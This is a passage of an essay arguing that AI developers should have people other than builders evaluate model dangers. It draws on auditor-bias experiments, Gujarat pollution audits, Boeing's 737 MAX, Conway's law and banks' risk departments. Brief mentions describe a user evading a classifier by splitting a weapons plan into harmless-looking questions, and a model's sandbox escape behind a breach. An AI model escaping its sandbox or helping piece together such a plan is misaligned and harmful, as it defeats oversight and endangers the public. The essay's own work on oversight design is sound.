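1. The people who build a product gain when the company releases it.
2. That gain, and their commitment to the work, affects what they believe about the product as well as what they report.
3. These pressures have less effect on a checker whom the builders don't control.
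4. The more reliable check is worth what the company loses in speed and knowledge.

If all four are true, someone other than the builders should measure a model's dangers and judge whether its safeguards work. The argument does not apply to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because that is part of building it. Builders can also test their own work, as long as nobody relies on those tests alone.

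### What builders gain from a release

Few people dispute that builders gain from a release. A researcher at a frontier developer may own stock in the company, and one who doesn't still has months of work and a reputation at stake. Executives often have bonuses at stake too. At Boeing, product safety made up only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022, according to the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in 2024 for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

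Builders also lose if their product does harm, but that risk does not fully offset the gain from releasing it. The gain comes quickly and is nearly certain, while the loss may never come, or may come years later when the people responsible have moved on. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would face lawsuits and perhaps closure, but much of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Companies do sometimes give up the quicker gain, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra in August 2026.

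Builders have a strong reason to look for flaws that customers would notice, because a model that writes broken code loses sales. Nearly all paying customers would find a model just as useful if it could also help a novice make a biological weapon, so pride in good work gives builders less reason to look for that kind of danger.

### Experiments on auditors and agents

An evaluator who knows that a model is dangerous might soften the report. Another might sincerely think the model is safe because they have spent six months hoping it is. Penalties for false reports could deter the first evaluator but not the second, who believes the report is true. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether a conflict of interest changes people's private judgments as well as their public statements.

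The researchers first studied 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to accept the company's accounts. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

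Eight percentage points is a modest difference, but it came from a line or two of text about an imaginary client. These auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it is impossible to tell whether working for the company made auditors lenient or working for the investor made them strict. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Other evidence on professionals is mixed. In the experiment on obsolete inventory, for example, external auditors' estimates did not depend on whom they advised.

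The other two experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, compared public advice with private judgment. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a company called E-Settle. The agents first gave advice that both sides could see. They then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would read, and were told to be as impartial as they could. A panel of finance and accounting professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents whose private figure came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

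The agents had nothing to gain from bias in the private valuation. Yet in the second experiment the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figures by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

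Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in private bias between agents who received a fixed $9, agents who earned more if their client got a better price, and agents who hoped the client would reward them with future business. In the third experiment, every agent received the fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Agents who never met the client leaned toward the client's side by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Each experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay or friendship.

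The agents may also have repeated their public position in private to seem consistent. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel this pressure even more strongly. That is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about whether the agents' beliefs had changed. The participants also didn't risk a lawsuit, and some economists think that risk is enough to keep real auditors honest. Moore and colleagues are skeptical because the incentives for bias tend to be immediate, while the penalties are distant and uncertain.

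If the results carry over to AI companies, taking away an evaluator's stock would not be enough to remove the bias while the evaluator still worked for the head of research. But the buyers' agents erred about as far in one direction as the sellers' agents did in the other, so an evaluator on a separate safety team, whose job is to find dangers, may start to see too many. A board might still prefer to hear from two groups with opposite biases, because it can compare their accounts and ask why they differ.

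### Polluting factories in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence on what happens when checkers stop depending on the people they check. It reports a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

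The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
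- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particulate matter, with 73% just below it. According to the back-checks, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

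Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. So the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new system.

Plants under the new system responded by cutting pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

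Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, unless somebody repeated the readings, a plant could secretly pay an auditor whose official fee came from the central pool. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, which is some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

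The experiment therefore can't show what a new reporting line would do for a safety team. Auditors under both systems sent their reports to the same two places. They all worked for outside firms, whereas an AI developer's evaluators are employees who may work beside the builders for years. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than an estimate of how much a model would help a novice, on which two honest teams could disagree. A developer could still adopt back-checks by having another team rerun a random fifth of its evaluations without warning.

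Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up numbers. The experiment is strong evidence that depending on the people they check can corrupt checkers' reports, and that a company or regulator can reduce the problem. It is weaker evidence about honest people whose judgment has shifted.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that is closer to an AI company's situation because it compares two teams inside one credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was more involved in the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The teams may have differed in skill or information as well as in their ties to the business, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

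### Boeing's 737 MAX

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on checkers who work for the builder. However, researchers have studied risk departments in banks, and investigators examined NASA's safety staff after the space shuttle Columbia was lost. The best-known recent case is Boeing's 737 MAX. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

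The FAA certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, this group had more than 1,000 members when the expert panel reviewed it. When they approve a design or witness a test, they represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing, even though Boeing pays them.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, traces the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its management, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It also reports that in a 2016 Boeing survey of its FAA representatives, 39% of respondents said they felt "undue pressure" from management to make decisions in the company's interest.

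The survey doesn't show that any of them approved something they thought was unsafe. Pressure may not have been the main reason MCAS was approved, because the engineers' wrong assumptions about how fast pilots would react could also have misled a checker who didn't work for Boeing. But 39% is a lot for people whose job required them to act as if Boeing were not their employer. They also answered two years before the first crash, so hindsight can't explain the result.

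The FAA did not work for Boeing, but it also failed. The committee blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it should oversee. The FAA also seems to have had trouble following the technical details. In 2015, a Boeing employee wrote that FAA officials at a presentation on the MAX were "like dogs watching T.V." Defenders of integrated safety work can fairly take this as a warning that formal independence does little good if the checker doesn't understand the product.

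After the crashes, Boeing tried to protect its FAA representatives better. In 2021 it moved their administration away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson program to advise them. The FAA's expert panel, which drew on more than 250 interviews, found that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and how staff were ranked for furloughs.

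For some engineers, the change existed only on paper, because they rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's annual audit of each engineer's work for the FAA also involved the company supervisor who had authority over that engineer's pay and career. Some representatives said that after they or others raised concerns about interference, managers treated them differently or changed their assignments.

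The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its reforms were working and received none, so the panel's judgment that the new structure is better rests mainly on interviews, surveys and company documents. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). An AI developer that moves its evaluators into a new department could learn from Boeing's experience, first by considering who will write the evaluators' performance reviews.

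### Integrity and a shared mission

Many people at AI companies might find this argument insulting. Safety staff often take the job because they worry about AI, and some builders share that worry. If everyone wants the model to be safe, it may seem unnecessary to protect the evaluators from their colleagues.

Integrity has some effect, since even the auditors who imagined working for the company rejected its accounts 71% of the time. But honest people can still be biased. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Honesty can't correct a bias that a person hasn't noticed. In the third experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their private valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but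 only 25% of the valuations were that close.

A shared mission could make the bias worse. A researcher who believes the world will be safer if their company leads the field has an unselfish reason to want a release, and people are less likely to distrust their own unselfish reasons. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest a similar explanation for why pay had so little effect in their experiment. People who take a side for reasons other than money may change their beliefs to match it, because they can't tell themselves that they did it for the money.

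Integrity also does little to protect an evaluator, who may be ignored, passed over for promotion or moved to another project after reporting an unwelcome result. A direct line to the board would offer some protection, as it does for a bank's chief risk officer. Even a company that completely trusted its evaluators' judgment would have this reason to separate them from the builders.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman go further and conclude that the only way to eliminate conflicts of interest may be to eliminate partisan allegiances. No company can fully do that with its own employees. A safety team that answers to the board is outside the builders' control, but the board also wants the company to succeed, and its members may want the release as much as the builders do. Separation inside a company can weaken the influence of a particular manager or project, but it can do little about an interest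 that the whole company shares.

### What separation costs

Even if separate checkers are more honest, they may not be worth the delay and the loss of knowledge. In Gujarat, the new system appeared to be worthwhile. Duflo and colleagues estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but the benefit estimate rests mostly on assumptions about how much damage pollution does. They call the numbers far from definitive.

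A pollution auditor needed only about a day for each visit. Duflo and colleagues point out that other auditors must learn a client's business before they are useful, and suggest assigning those auditors for longer than a year. Evaluators of frontier models probably also need longer assignments, because they have to learn how to draw out a model's abilities while the builders are still changing it. However, the longer they stay with one team, the more chance they have to adopt its point of view.

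Boeing's experience suggests that separation can also make people reluctant to talk to each other. Some FAA representatives and other engineers told the FAA's panel that they hesitated to collaborate on compliance, and that people sometimes saw heated technical discussions as interference. In some parts of the company, representatives could not exchange information openly with designers during the design phase, and the panel thought this might be hampering the engineering. It recommended that Boeing make clear to both sides that the representatives may mentor designers and help them prepare evidence of compliance without undue influence.

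The drawbacks of separation depend on the work. Having a separate team rerun the biological tests on a finished model takes time and computing power, but its members can still talk to the builders. A rule that keeps evaluators out of design meetings is harder to justify, because a design is easiest to change at that stage and the builders have less invested in any particular answer. The case for separation is strongest just before a release, when the builders have the most to lose from a bad result and the company may not be able to undo a mistake.

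## The argument that a separate safety team produces bolted-on safety

Critics of separation argue that a company with its safety staff in another department tends to add safety measures to a finished product, because those staff had little part in the discussions that shaped it. The argument combines Conway's law, a claim about organizations, with a claim about safety from accident research.

### Conway's law

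Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that an organization that designs a system is "constrained" to copy its own pattern of communication in the design. In one of his examples, a research company assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

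Conway reasoned that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed on how. If two groups of designers never talk, their parts will have no planned connection. The pattern of connections within a system should therefore look a lot like the pattern of communication among its designers.

Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his article because he hadn't proved his thesis. The editors had a point, since Conway himself put the word "proof" in quotation marks and admitted in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation between two groups.

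Conway also argued that managers rule out some designs as soon as they divide up the work. A design that needs two groups to cooperate closely will make little progress if those groups have no reason to meet. He thought the effect was stronger in large organizations, where it is harder to change who talks to whom.

An AI developer that wants to stop its model from helping a novice make a biological weapon can remove dangerous material from the training data or change what later training rewards. It can also leave the model unchanged and put a classifier between it and the user. Changing the data or the rewards takes a lot of discussion with the people who train the model, who will worry that it may get worse at legitimate biology. A team in another department can build a classifier with much less help, because the classifier mostly needs the text that goes into and comes out of the model.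 The team can also write a test for the finished model. A safety team that rarely talks to the people who train the model will probably propose a classifier or a test.

This argument shows only that a separate team will produce an attached safety measure. To show that this is bad, the critics must also claim that safety depends on how the whole system works, so nobody can supply it as a separate part.

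Separate teams probably talk to each other less. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) cites research showing that communication is easier within teams than between them, and some of Boeing's engineers told the FAA's expert panel that separation had made them hesitate to collaborate. But the drop in communication varies. Conway expected communication to follow the organization chart only to the extent that a company's rules make people talk along lines of command. The critics are not describing a safety team that has its own boss but sees the builders every day.

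### How often designs copy organizations

Management researchers call Conway's idea the mirroring hypothesis. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of it, covering software, cars, computer chips, aircraft and other products. In 50 of these, researchers examined whether the technical connections in a company's or industry's products matched the ties between the people who made them, such as communicating, working in the same place or having the same employer. The match was strong in 35 studies (70%), partial in 11 (22%) and absent in four (8%). Among the 16 studies of ties within a single firm, which are the most relevant to an AI developer, the match was strong in 12.

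The results were different for open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software, where 10 of 18 studies found no match. Volunteers in different parts of the world sometimes changed the same module on the same day, and many coordinated by looking at each other's code instead of talking. AI developers are firms, but their engineers use similar tools, so a safety team that can read the training code and logs may need fewer meetings than Conway would have expected.

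Colfer and Baldwin's sample was far from random, as they acknowledge, and more than a quarter of the studies were about software. Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, describes the support for the hypothesis as inconsistent. Still, 70% is a high rate of support for a pattern that researchers looked for in so many industries.

A more serious difficulty for the critics is that a company may organize its teams around a design it already has, in which case moving the safety team would not change the design. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures*, give a reason to think Conway was right that organization shapes design: an organization's habits of communication and problem-solving limit where its members look for new solutions. Colfer and Baldwin think the influence can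 run either way.

Companies can also resist the tendency. When open-source developers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team at Netscape rebuilt it with more clearly separated parts, even though the design did not match how the team itself worked. Colfer and Baldwin found four such cases and concluded that they contradict Conway's claim that organizations are "constrained" to produce designs that mirror their own structure. In each case, managers and engineers had made the new design a top priority. A developer with a separate safety team could presumably integrate safety in the same way, but it would have to keep making that a priority.

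The critics also need to show that companies perform worse when people who should talk to each other don't. Colfer and Baldwin describe ten studies in which companies divided up the work before they understood how the parts affected each other, and performed poorly. Chrysler had a similar experience when it gave a supplier written specifications for the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies started again. On the second attempt they held face-to-face meetings and spoke by phone every day, and the wipers worked.

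Chrysler and its supplier fixed the problem by talking more while remaining separate companies, which suggests that a safety team could also fix problems by talking more with the builders, without joining their department. Twenty other studies described companies whose staff learned about technology well beyond their own tasks, and all of these companies did well. Those results probably overstate how well such companies do, because management researchers like to study successful companies.

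### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

Slightly under half of the studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed examined whether designs and organizations match, and the rest looked at how well organizations performed with and without a match. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili asked whether a company's organization could predict which parts of a product would fail. They studied Windows Vista, which several thousand Microsoft engineers had worked on and which had 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) and more than 50 million lines of code.

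The researchers calculated eight measures for each file from Microsoft's staff records and its history of code changes. Three were the number of engineers who had edited the file, the number of those engineers who had left the company, and the number of edits. The other five described how concentrated the work was. One was the number of large organizations within the company that had each made more than 10% of the edits.

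Nagappan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the files and used it to predict which of the rest would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the files that the model flagged were in fact failure-prone, and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone files. They then compared the organizational measures with five more traditional predictors across the whole system:

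| Predictor | Share of flagged files that were failure-prone | Share of failure-prone files that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests covered | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

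Microsoft could have predicted failures better from its staff records and edit history than from the bugs its own testers had found. But the study doesn't show that reorganizing the company would have prevented any failures. A file that is hard to get right may attract more engineers and more edits, and its difficulty may also explain why it fails. The comparison also slightly overstates the value of the organizational measures, because one of the eight, the number of edits, also appears in the rival model based on code changes. All the data came from one product at one company.

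Nagappan and colleagues did not test Conway's law itself, because they never checked whether Vista's design resembled Microsoft's organization. *The Effect of Branching Strategies on Software Quality* comes closer to testing it by studying branches, the parallel copies of code that groups in large software projects work on before merging them. Like the Nagappan study, it found a correlation. In Windows Vista and Windows 7, failure rates after release were higher where the branches did not match the company's organization.

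These findings don't transfer easily to the safety of an AI model. The Windows researchers counted failures, meaning cases where the software didn't do what it should. But a model that gives a novice excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus may be working as its engineers intended when they trained it to be helpful with biology.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote the missile experiment described earlier, has spent much of her career on this difference. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that safety is a system property, since a system can be unsafe even when every part does what its designers specified. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, because the danger depends on what the valve is connected to.

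One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. When it unfolded its landing legs on the way down, the movement produced false signals in the sensors. This noise was normal and the engineers expected it, but the software engineers had been told to treat such a signal as a sign that the spacecraft had landed. The software therefore shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed.

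The legs and the software each worked and would have passed a test against their own requirements, but they affected each other in a way that the designers of the whole system had not taken into account. Conway's law is about connections that designers plan, whereas the missing conversation in this case left an unplanned one.

The example supports only part of the critics' case. To notice the problem, someone had to know about both the noise in the legs and the rule in the software. An engineer who worked only on the legs would have been badly placed to do that, however well integrated into the leg team. A separate safety team with access to both designs might have done better if it had looked before the launch and asked what else could produce a landing signal.

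Leveson nevertheless strongly criticizes companies that separate safety engineering from design. She thinks this separation is "almost guaranteed" to make their safety spending a poor investment, mainly because the safety engineers' results arrive too late. She cites an estimate by Frola and Miller that engineers make 70–80% of the most critical safety decisions during early concept development. If a safety analysis arrives after that, the designers can't afford to start over, so they either argue that the danger isn't serious or patch the design they have.

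That estimate comes from outside AI, and the Alignment Newsletter, which summarizes AI safety research, points out that Leveson's book is mainly about mechanical systems. An AI developer can change a model's behavior quite late in its training, whereas NASA could not easily have redesigned the lander shortly before launch. But late changes to a model still take time and computing power, and its builders will have the same reasons to defend what they have made.

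Leveson also favors some separation. NASA once had agency-wide safety standards, but over time it let individual programs set their own under the program manager's control, and budget and performance pressures weakened them. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA moved responsibility for the standards outside the projects, and she credits this change with protecting the standards from further dilution. So she wants safety engineers to work on the design from the start, but she doesn't want project managers to decide how safe it must be.

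### Training a model and filtering its answers

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) rank protection systems and redundancy (backup parts) among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the danger, for example by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to replacing the material is to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, so the model never learns it. A classifier that blocks harmful answers is a protection system. Training the model to refuse is somewhere in between, because it changes the model but leaves the knowledge there. That is why OpenAI's testers can measure dangerous abilities with a version that almost never refuses.

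A change made in training stays with the model wherever people use it, at least until someone retrains it, while a filter works only where the company runs it. Thieves who copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would get the model without the filter. The company's staff might also use the model without the filter if they start before engineers have connected it.

Filters can also fail in much the same way as the Mars Polar Lander. Suppose a user splits a weapons project into 20 questions that each look like ordinary laboratory work. The classifier correctly passes every question, and the model correctly answers it. No part has failed, but the user now has the whole plan. Refusal training may not help much either if the model judges each question on its own. A better defense would be to review everything the user has asked over several weeks. To build it, the safety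 team would have to work with the engineers who design customer accounts and decide how long to keep records. A team with few contacts in the company would find this kind of measure hardest to propose.

Filters have advantages too. Engineers can update a classifier in response to a new trick without retraining the model, and they can measure separately how much it catches. A company can also switch it off for a vetted vaccine laboratory, whereas removing the biology from the training data would make the model worse for that laboratory too.

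The evidence from spacecraft and operating systems can't show which method works better for a language model. A fair comparison would test four versions of one model: one without protection, one with safety training, one with a classifier, and one with both. The same attackers would spend equal time on each. The researchers would count successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests, and measure the extra computation. The version with both protections would also show whether they tend to miss the same attacks, which would make the second protection less useful.

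Even clear evidence that training works better than filters would support the critics' case for integrating safety teams only if separate teams build more filters and make fewer changes to training, as Conway's law suggests they would. They might not, because builders can write classifiers, and a separate team can persuade builders to change the training data.

### Lifeboats, release tests and auditors

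Defenders of separate teams can reply that bolted-on safety measures are often what a system needs. Dulac and colleagues themselves point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Nobody knows how to train a model that never misbehaves, so an AI developer has good reason to want safeguards that still work when training fails. A filter is most useful if its designers do not share all the model builders' assumptions, and some separation between the two groups may help with that.

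An extra safety layer can add new dangers. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. Safety layers also need money and attention after their designers have moved on. Leveson describes the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. The plant had several protections, but managers had turned off the refrigeration unit to save money, and the water jets meant to catch escaping gas reached less than half the height of the leak.

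A release test can also influence a design long before anyone runs it. If builders know from the start that a model must pass a certain biological test, they have a reason to think about the training data early, even if they never meet the testers. Conway suggested in a note that design groups almost never compromise their own design for another group unless they absolutely have to. A test that can block a release forces them to compromise, but an advisory test may not.

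This works best for dangers that people already understand. Colfer and Baldwin explain that companies can handle a well-understood connection between two parts with a rule or a standard, while new technology requires people to talk while they work. A developer could probably write down in advance how much help with a known pathogen is too much. A test for the sandbox escape that led to the Hugging Face breach would have been harder to write, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Builders may also prepare for the test and ignore whatever it leaves out.

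The argument for integration is therefore strongest for the engineers who make the model itself safer. They choose data, design rewards and build monitoring into the tools that the model uses, and they can't do this well from a separate team. The argument applies less directly to evaluators, who don't build any part of the model. Builders need the evaluators' findings while there is still time to change the training, but a company can arrange that by testing earlier and giving evaluators access to unfinished models, without putting both groups under the same boss.

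Conway's law also applies to people who manage risk across the company, because Conway used the word "system" broadly. He included theories, and gave the example of an accident investigation made up of smaller explanations that have to fit together. A company's assessment of its own risks is a system in this sense. If one group writes about biology, another about cybersecurity and a third about AI self-improvement, the assessment will probably have three separate chapters. A danger that involves two subjects, such as a cyberattack on a biology laboratory, could easily be missing from all of them. Moving each specialist closer to the builders would not fix this, because the specialists need to talk to each other.

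Conway's law gives no reason to integrate auditors, because an auditor who checks whether the classifiers were switched on isn't designing part of the product. But auditors depend on someone acting on what they find. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, a team from the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, inspected it and reported leaking valves, faulty gauges and a water curtain that was too weak, but nobody made the changes the team recommended.

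## How the three lines model has fared in banks

Banks employed risk managers and internal auditors before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. British taxpayers still had to put up as much as £133 billion in cash to rescue some of them, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in *Changing banking for good* (2013). The commission found that the three lines model seemed to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" and that much of the system had become a box-ticking exercise, in a passage the consultancy Rhizome quotes in *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?*

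Most banks have kept the model anyway. Its defenders argue that the idea is good but banks carried it out badly. That may well be true, but it is an easy argument to make after any failure.

### What the checkers knew at Société Générale and UBS

*The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes two well-documented cases from the start of the financial crisis. It draws on a 2008 report by Société Générale's inspection department and a report that UBS gave its shareholders the same year.

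Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorized speculative positions for more than a year. He belonged to the first line and hid the risk. Second-line staff in the back office and the risk control department found irregularities in the records and opened several inquiries. Kerviel gave them false explanations, and nobody in either department challenged him forcefully enough to discover the truth.

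The staff had evidence from sources other than Kerviel, but they let him explain it away. A risk analyst gains little by calculating a desk's exposure from the bank's own records if the trader's word is enough to close the matter.

Traders at UBS, a Swiss bank, built up large positions in derivatives tied to American home loans, and the bank's controls and financial reporting systems were inadequate for these positions. Information about the positions was diluted in general reports and did not reach top management, which concealed how much the bank stood to lose if the mortgage market fell. Internal auditors reviewed the trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but they took months to validate and finish their report. Arndorfer and Minto consider that delay critical. The bank nearly failed because of its losses in 2007.

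In both banks, people outside the trading desk found signs of trouble before the losses became known, but those at Société Générale accepted a bad answer and those at UBS were too slow. Neither case is a good test of the model in its present form, because both predate the IIA's 2013 version and it is hard to tell how closely the banks followed earlier ones.

### Traders' pay

Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses in how banks have practiced the model. The first is that the model gives traders and their managers, who make up the first line, the main responsibility for controlling risk, but banks have mostly paid them for making money. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying none to a trader who misses a control objective. They admit that it is difficult to decide what a bank should pay a trader who meets the control objective but brings in no revenue.

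The Parliamentary Commission wanted regulators to be able to make banks defer much of a bonus for up to ten years. This would allow the bonus to be cancelled if the trades later went bad, but banks would still be rewarding profit.

Defenders of the model can fairly reply that it didn't create these incentives. Traders in a bank with no risk department would have the same reasons to take too much risk, and nobody to question them. The criticism is stronger against the assumption that traders will act as risk managers because a policy document gives them that role. Zhivitskaya's doctoral thesis, *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (2015), drew on 61 interviews and 17 weeks inside financial firms in London. It found that risk staff and auditors always used the language of the three lines, but employees in the first line never called themselves that, and many did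 not know what the phrase meant.

### Risk staff who are too close, or too junior

The second weakness Arndorfer and Minto list is that risk departments lack independence. Most formally report to the board, but day to day they deal mainly with senior management and the business, whose views they may come to share.

The Parliamentary Commission blamed this partly on status. Staff who earned revenue dominated those in risk, compliance and audit, and the commission thought reorganizing a bank was very unlikely to fix this on its own. It proposed that a bank should need the agreement of its non-executive directors (those who don't also manage the bank) to dismiss its chief risk officer, and that a named director should be personally responsible for protecting the officer's independence. It also supported letting control staff help assess the performance of front-line staff, but warned that letting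 front-line staff help assess control staff further weakens the second line.

These remedies are specific, and an AI developer could copy most of them. But separation can go too far. *The three lines of defence*, an editorial on the trade site Risk.net, mentions fears that risk managers will become either pushovers or too distant to help the business solve its problems. At an investment bank that Zhivitskaya observed, risk managers from a central department were supposed to spend time on the trading floor each week, but most of those she interviewed said they didn't always manage it.

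Zhivitskaya also describes an insurer that tried to make its risk staff more independent by changing their bonuses. Part of each bonus, often half, had depended on the company's results. A new chief risk officer made the whole bonus depend on personal performance, as it already did for the auditors. A senior employee objected that risk staff are there to help the company make better decisions, so they should share in the results. The objection has some force, but staff whose bonuses depend on this year's profit also have a reason not to reduce it. Basing the whole bonus on personal performance, however, gives whoever judges that performance more influence over the risk staff.

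According to Arndorfer and Minto, even an independent risk department may lack the skill to challenge traders. Its staff have to check complicated mathematical models and value assets that are rarely traded. People who can do this well can usually earn more, and reach more senior positions, on the business side of the bank. This is a strong argument against expecting much from a second line with poorly paid staff, but a fairly weak one against having a second line at all, since the three lines model doesn't prevent a bank from paying its risk staff better.

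Arndorfer and Minto use the Kerviel case as their example of a lack of skill, but their account fits a lack of authority just as well. The control staff knew enough to ask about the trades, and may have given way because Kerviel's side of the bank had higher standing. The distinction matters because training would not help someone who already suspects the truth but doesn't dare to insist on it.

### Auditors who look in the wrong place

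The fourth weakness is that internal audit's yearly risk assessment depends on the knowledge and experience of particular people. Auditors can't examine everything, so they use this assessment to decide which parts of the bank to audit. If they misjudge which parts are riskiest, they will spend the year auditing less risky ones.

Arndorfer and Minto use UBS as an example of this, but it is an odd one, because the auditors there chose the right desk and found real weaknesses. The case is better evidence that auditors work more slowly than traders, who can greatly enlarge a position while a report is under review. A bank could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to warn the board before the full report is ready. This would cause some false alarms, and the managers under audit would complain about them.

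### Several people in charge

Some critics object to having three lines at all. Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018, in a passage that Schuett quotes, "When there are several people in charge—no one really is". A trader may take a chance because he expects the risk department to object if it is too dangerous. The risk department may let it pass because it expects the auditors to look at it later. Each may then be less careful than they would be alone.

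The Parliamentary Commission saw the same problem at the top of the banks, where executives avoided blame by claiming ignorance or saying that a committee had made the decision. It recommended assigning every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work. It also warned against blurring the lines, because if compliance staff help design a product, the business may feel it no longer has to worry about the rules, and those staff may find it harder to police the product afterwards.

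In principle, the model answers the criticism by keeping responsibility for managing a risk with the first line, however many others review it. Whether this works depends on whom the bank holds accountable after a loss. If it punishes the risk department for missing a bad trade but lets the desk head keep a bonus, employees will conclude that the risk department is responsible for the desk's risks. Rhizome similarly argues that holding only the risk function accountable sends a confusing signal about each group's role.

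The lines may also be less separate than they look. Zhivitskaya points out that everyone in a bank's management ultimately reports to the chief executive, even those who also report to the board's committees. She doubts that the system will work well unless people who don't report to the chief executive also oversee it.

### Seeing only what the first line shows

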